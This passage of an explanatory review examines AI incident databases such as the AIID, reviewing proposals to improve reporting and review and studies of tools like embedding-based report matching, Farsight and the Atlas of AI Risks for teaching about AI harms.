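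Ten of the 14 had fields for harms, benefits or similar issues, but only one, a casebook from the technology company Fujitsu, referred explicitly to ethical principles. None showed how the people involved saw the issue differently, or how two principles conflicted. The AIID did best at connecting cases, through its variants, lists of similar incidents and taxonomies. But neither it nor the others explained important differences between similar cases, such as why a tool caused harm in one place and worked well in another.

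The reviewers examined records about software that scores teachers, two of them from the AIID. These mostly concerned teachers who had received bad scores or lost their jobs, often without being able to find out how the software had reached its result. Some systems adjust for pupils' backgrounds to make scores fairer, because a teacher in a poor district may otherwise look worse than one in a rich district. Only one of the reports mentioned this. A student who read only the others would learn that an opaque algorithm treated teachers unfairly, which may be true, but would miss the harder question of whether a school should accept a less transparent score to get a fairer one.

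The linked news articles contained more of this than the databases' own fields, but the 2023 lesson gave students little reason to look for it. None of its six questions asked why anyone had wanted the system or who had defended it. Feffer and colleagues chose to focus on awareness of harm, and said that critical thinking and ethical reasoning were just as important but outside the aim of the activity. The criticism by Knight and colleagues therefore applies less to that one lesson than to a course that uses incident records as its main source of cases. They studied the design of the databases and did not test students, so it is not yet known whether extra fields would help anyone reason better.

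### The editors' reply

The editors accept that their records are incomplete, but argue that some uncertainty would remain under any system. A company may withhold the technical details, or nobody may have them because the system logged too little or someone destroyed the logs. It can also be impossible to prove that an AI system caused a harm, since that depends on what would have happened without it. Dutch officials, for example, might have accused some of the same families anyway. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that these gaps would remain even if the law required companies to report incidents, and that aviation and cybersecurity records are useful despite similar gaps.

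The GMF taxonomy records uncertainty by marking each label as "known" or "potential". It also stores the passage that supports the label and the reasoning of the person who chose it. For example, an editor could mark a face recognition system's identification of the wrong man as "known" and unrepresentative training data as a "potential" cause. If a court case later revealed how the company had trained the system, another editor could change "potential" to "known". Students could then see which parts of the story are established and which are an expert's guess, a distinction that news headlines rarely make.

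This deals well with missing facts, though in 2024 it covered only the 188 incidents with GMF labels. The editors say their basic procedure for creating an incident does not explicitly deal with uncertainty. Marking labels also can't help with harms that never reached the database, such as the credit-scoring case, because they have no entry to mark.

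## What improvements did the authors propose, and which have been tried?

Feffer and colleagues proposed making it easier to submit reports to the AI Incident Database, automating some of the review, and rewarding contributors better. They also made recommendations for teaching AI ethics. Since then, researchers have tested software that matches new reports to existing incidents, but not in the editors' daily work. Two other groups have built tools that present incidents or AI risks in a new form, and tested them on people outside the classroom.

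### Easier reporting and better rewards

Students in the 2023 class found cases on their social media but had to go to a separate website to report them. Feffer and colleagues suggested a browser plug-in that would let people report an incident with one click.

The AI Incident Database already had one shortcut, "quick add" links, which the authors counted in the review queue. In spring 2024 its front page still had a box for pasting such a link. In mid-2026 its menu offered a submission form, a news digest and risk checklists, but no plug-in. The Chrome Web Store lists an extension, *Ai Reporter*, that lets people flag harmful AI outputs with one click, but it appears to be unrelated to the database and had six users in August 2026. Outsiders could try to build a plug-in, since the database invites anyone to contribute an app that works with its data.

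One-click reporting would save contributors time, but editors would still have to read the article and fill in the missing details. According to a developers' test version of the front page, the AI Incident Database processes full reports before those that contain only a link. If the live site follows the same rule, submissions from a plug-in that sent only links would wait behind full reports. The plug-in would be more useful if it also copied the article's title, date and text.

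Feffer and colleagues proposed rewards in response to the students' wish for more contributors. The AI Incident Database already had a leaderboard, which ranks people by their submissions. The researchers suggested adding other incentives, such as bias bounties, which reward people for finding bias in an AI system, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. The leaderboard was still in the site's menu in mid-2026, but it was not in the front-page menu in November. Neither menu lists a bounty.

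Money is one likely obstacle. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes incident databases as dependent on volunteers and inconsistent donations. A flat payment per report could also widen the existing gaps, because the easiest cases to find are English-language stories about famous companies. A reward for cases from neglected countries or languages might do more good.

### Automating part of the review

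Students thought faster review would make the database more credible and easier to use. Feffer and colleagues proposed software that would help editors decide which reports to review first and flag duplicates. They wanted people to keep control because they thought human oversight and careful labelling added a lot to the database's value.

People still review the submissions. Atherton and colleagues described editors deciding together whether an event counts as an incident, and the current guide by Atherton and McGregor sets out a two-pass procedure for editors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which introduces a tracker built on the database, also states that the AIID's team reviews every submitted report. Putting full reports ahead of bare links is a simple kind of ranking, but it ranks submissions by how complete they are, not by how serious the harm was.

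Other organisations automate more of the work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify each incident from the AIID's reports, rate its severity in ten categories of harm, and suggest possible causes. The OECD's monitor also uses AI to summarise events. One of its entries, *Urban VPN Chrome Extension Secretly Harvests Millions of AI Chatbot Conversations* (2025), concerns a browser extension with over 6 million users that secretly collected and sold people's conversations with chatbots. The monitor's explanation for including it begins with the fact that it involved AI systems. An AIID editor might well reject the case, because the chatbots didn't cause the harm, and an extension could steal messages from an email site in much the same way. Feffer and colleagues wanted people to keep making this kind of judgement.

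### Matching new reports to known incidents

To help editors find out whether a new report belongs to an existing incident, Russo and colleagues built a method in 2025 that suggests likely matches. It works in four steps:

1. The software joins the report's title to its full text, then removes emojis, line breaks and very common words.
2. A language model turns the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the title and description of every incident.
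3. The software compares the report's embedding, a, with each incident's embedding, b, using cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the two texts should be in meaning.
4. It lists the incidents from most to least similar, and the editor chooses.

For example, in incident 2, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. The incident's title mentions "bear spray" and injured workers, while one news headline mentions "bear repellent" and workers who needed treatment. The numbers also differ, with 24 people taken to hospital in the incident's description and 54 treated in the headline. Exact word matching would miss some of these connections, but embeddings can place the two texts close together.

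Russo and colleagues used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, taken from the database in October 2024. They trained the model on three quarters of the reports and tested it on 475 others. These are the shares of test reports for which the right incident appeared near the top of the list:

| Method | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Best embedding model, title only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
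| Best embedding model, title and full text | 98.2% | 99.0% |

Their ranking scores imply that the full-text version put the right incident first about 95% of the time. Scores dropped with titles alone, which is another reason for a plug-in to send more than a link.

In a second experiment, Russo and colleagues added training reports in date order. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with the smallest training set to 95.3% with the largest. It fell to 88.3% partway through, although they describe the improvement as consistent.

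A more serious limit is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. With 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, roughly one report in five must have been the first about its incident. When those reports arrived, the correct answer would have been "none of these", but the method always produces a ranked list. An editor could treat low similarity as a sign that an event is new, but Russo and colleagues didn't test how well that works. The method could speed up part of an editor's search, but editors would still have to decide which reports to read first and whether an event qualifies as an incident. Russo and colleagues left a trial in the editors' real workflow for later.

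### Recommendations for teaching

Feffer and colleagues want AI ethics to be a core part of AI education. Their university offered many courses on technology and society, but most were electives that ran irregularly and covered specialised, mostly computational topics.

The authors also recommend giving safety and accountability more weight relative to fairness, transparency and privacy. They base this partly on the shift in the class's answers, which could easily have been due to chance. Their better argument comes from Raji and colleagues, who observed in 2022 that even people who want to regulate AI often assume that it works. A medical tool that gives everyone wrong answers won't help patients, even if it is equally accurate for all groups. Before the lesson, many students said they wanted to learn about fairness tools, and none named safety as a topic of interest, although nine chose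 it as the most urgent value.

The other three recommendations reflect what students hoped to get from the course:

- **A systematic framework.** Students wanted an organised way to identify and evaluate ethical problems.
- **Critical thinking.** They wanted to reason about cases where two values conflict.
- **Constructive dialogue.** They wanted practice in talking with people who see things differently. Fewer than three had mentioned working with non-technical people as part of an AI expert's role.

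The database's 2026 menus have no section for teachers. The closest thing to a framework is the editors' guide, which has separate categories for a system's developer and its deployer. In the 2023 lesson, a student who had read about cheating answered "Students, OpenAI" when asked who was responsible. With the guide's categories, the student would have had to distinguish the company that built the system from the people who used it. But the guide is written for editors, and there is no known trial of it in a class.

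There also appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the 2023 lesson or measures any other classroom use of an incident collection. *'The World of AI'* (Siddharth, Prince and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 study as background on the need for ethics training, but the course it describes doesn't use the AIID. Engineering and humanities teachers at Plaksha University in India taught the 14-week course together to 168 first-year students. It covered AI's effects on the environment, society and work.

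The students' average scores rose in all five areas assessed, by between 1.5 and 4 points out of ten. The largest rise, from 5.0 to 9.0, was for proposing an AI-based solution to a problem. However, the first scores came from individual questionnaires, with a language model marking the open answers, while the later ones were an outside evaluator's marks for group presentations. Groups can prepare a presentation and share the work, so their scores might have been higher even if the students had learned little. There was also no comparison group, so the result gives little guidance on how well this kind of course works, and none on the AIID.

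### Showing incidents to developers as they work

Unlike the classroom lesson, Farsight, a tool that researchers built at Google, shows people harms while they are designing an AI product. It works inside the software they use to write prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. If someone writes a prompt for a therapy chatbot, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 reports from the AIID, using embeddings much as Russo and colleagues did. A symbol shows how many reports are related, and clicking it opens a list of up to 30 headlines.

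Farsight also uses a language model to suggest how people might use or misuse the product and what harm could follow. In the full version, users can build these suggestions into a tree that leads from each use to the people affected and then to possible harms. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each participant first had ten minutes to list possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a filter for toxic text, using one of three randomly assigned aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide to thinking about harms. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

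The 14 people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms the second time, and the 14 who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Both increases were statistically significant. Those who had used the written guide listed an average of 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested whether each group had improved, not whether one had improved more than another. They suspect that the guide may have tired some people, which would make the tools look better by comparison.

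Unlike the classroom questionnaires, the study measured whether people could foresee harms from an unfamiliar product. They listed more harms, but the average scores for how likely and how severe those harms were didn't change significantly. The seven raters who scored the harms didn't know which tool each person had used. They agreed with each other only slightly, so there could be a real difference that the scores didn't show.

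The incidents may also have contributed little to the gains. Participants rated the incident list lower than Farsight's other features, and some found the articles too general or didn't want to stop and read them. The list for a maths tutor, for example, included stories about chatbots making things up. No group saw the incidents without the generated suggestions, so Wang and colleagues can't separate the two effects. In an earlier design study, ten employees rated 15 possible features, and a list of the latest incidents came last, at 2.4 out of 5, while related incidents scored 3.3. This suggests that a teacher might do better to choose cases close to what students are building than to show the newest ones.

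Some participants also reported, as the 2023 class had, that they could now see harms but didn't know what to do about them. One said this was "adding anxiety". The researchers later added links to safety resources.

Farsight's results don't replicate the classroom study's. The Farsight participants were employees who each worked alone with a researcher, and nobody asked them which value was most urgent. Neither study included a later test of whether the effect lasted.

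### An atlas of risks

*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) presents an interactive story meant to explain AI risks to people without technical training. It shows each use of a technology as a dot on a map. The story introduces the technology, picks out everyday uses, and sorts the dots by their level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Users can then explore the map and open a card for each use that lists its benefits, risks and ways to reduce those risks.

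Although the Atlas is connected to the AIID, the version they tested showed 138 uses of facial recognition rather than incidents. A language model had generated the uses and people had checked them. They recruited 140 US adults online and randomly gave half the Atlas. The other half got a dashboard modelled on the AIID's spatial view, which groups similar incidents on a map. Participants wrote an email asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others, then rated the tool.

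In the Atlas group, 53% agreed that the tool helped them understand both risks and benefits, compared with 32% in the dashboard group. If the tools were equally helpful, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The Atlas also scored 68 out of 100 for usability, compared with 50 for the dashboard. Atlas users spent longer exploring, which Bogucka and colleagues interpret as greater engagement.

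The random comparison group and the question about benefits are advantages over the classroom study, since incident records are mostly about harm. But the researchers had designed the Atlas to balance risks and benefits, and they acknowledge that the dashboard did this differently. The 53% therefore shows that one of the Atlas's main features worked, not that stories teach people more than a database does. The reported results also cover what people thought of the tool, not whether they could recall or foresee harms. Nobody in the study explored the AIID itself, so it wasn't a replication of the lesson.

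The researchers later made a version from real cases. They used a language model to infer what use of AI could have led to each of 649 incident descriptions, then merged similar results into 379 uses. For example, 53 descriptions involving self-driving taxis and delivery vehicles became a single dot on the map. Merging makes the collection easier to browse, but students can no longer see from the map that some failures have happened dozens of times.

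*The Atlas of AI Incidents in Mobile Computing* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), a related project, covers 54 uses of AI on mobile devices, all drawn from AIID incidents. Two experts classified 29 of them as low-risk under the EU's rules, including TikTok's recommendation system, although one incident linked it to disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Both teams suggest using their atlases in education and cite the 2023 study, but neither reports testing its incident-based version with students or anyone else.
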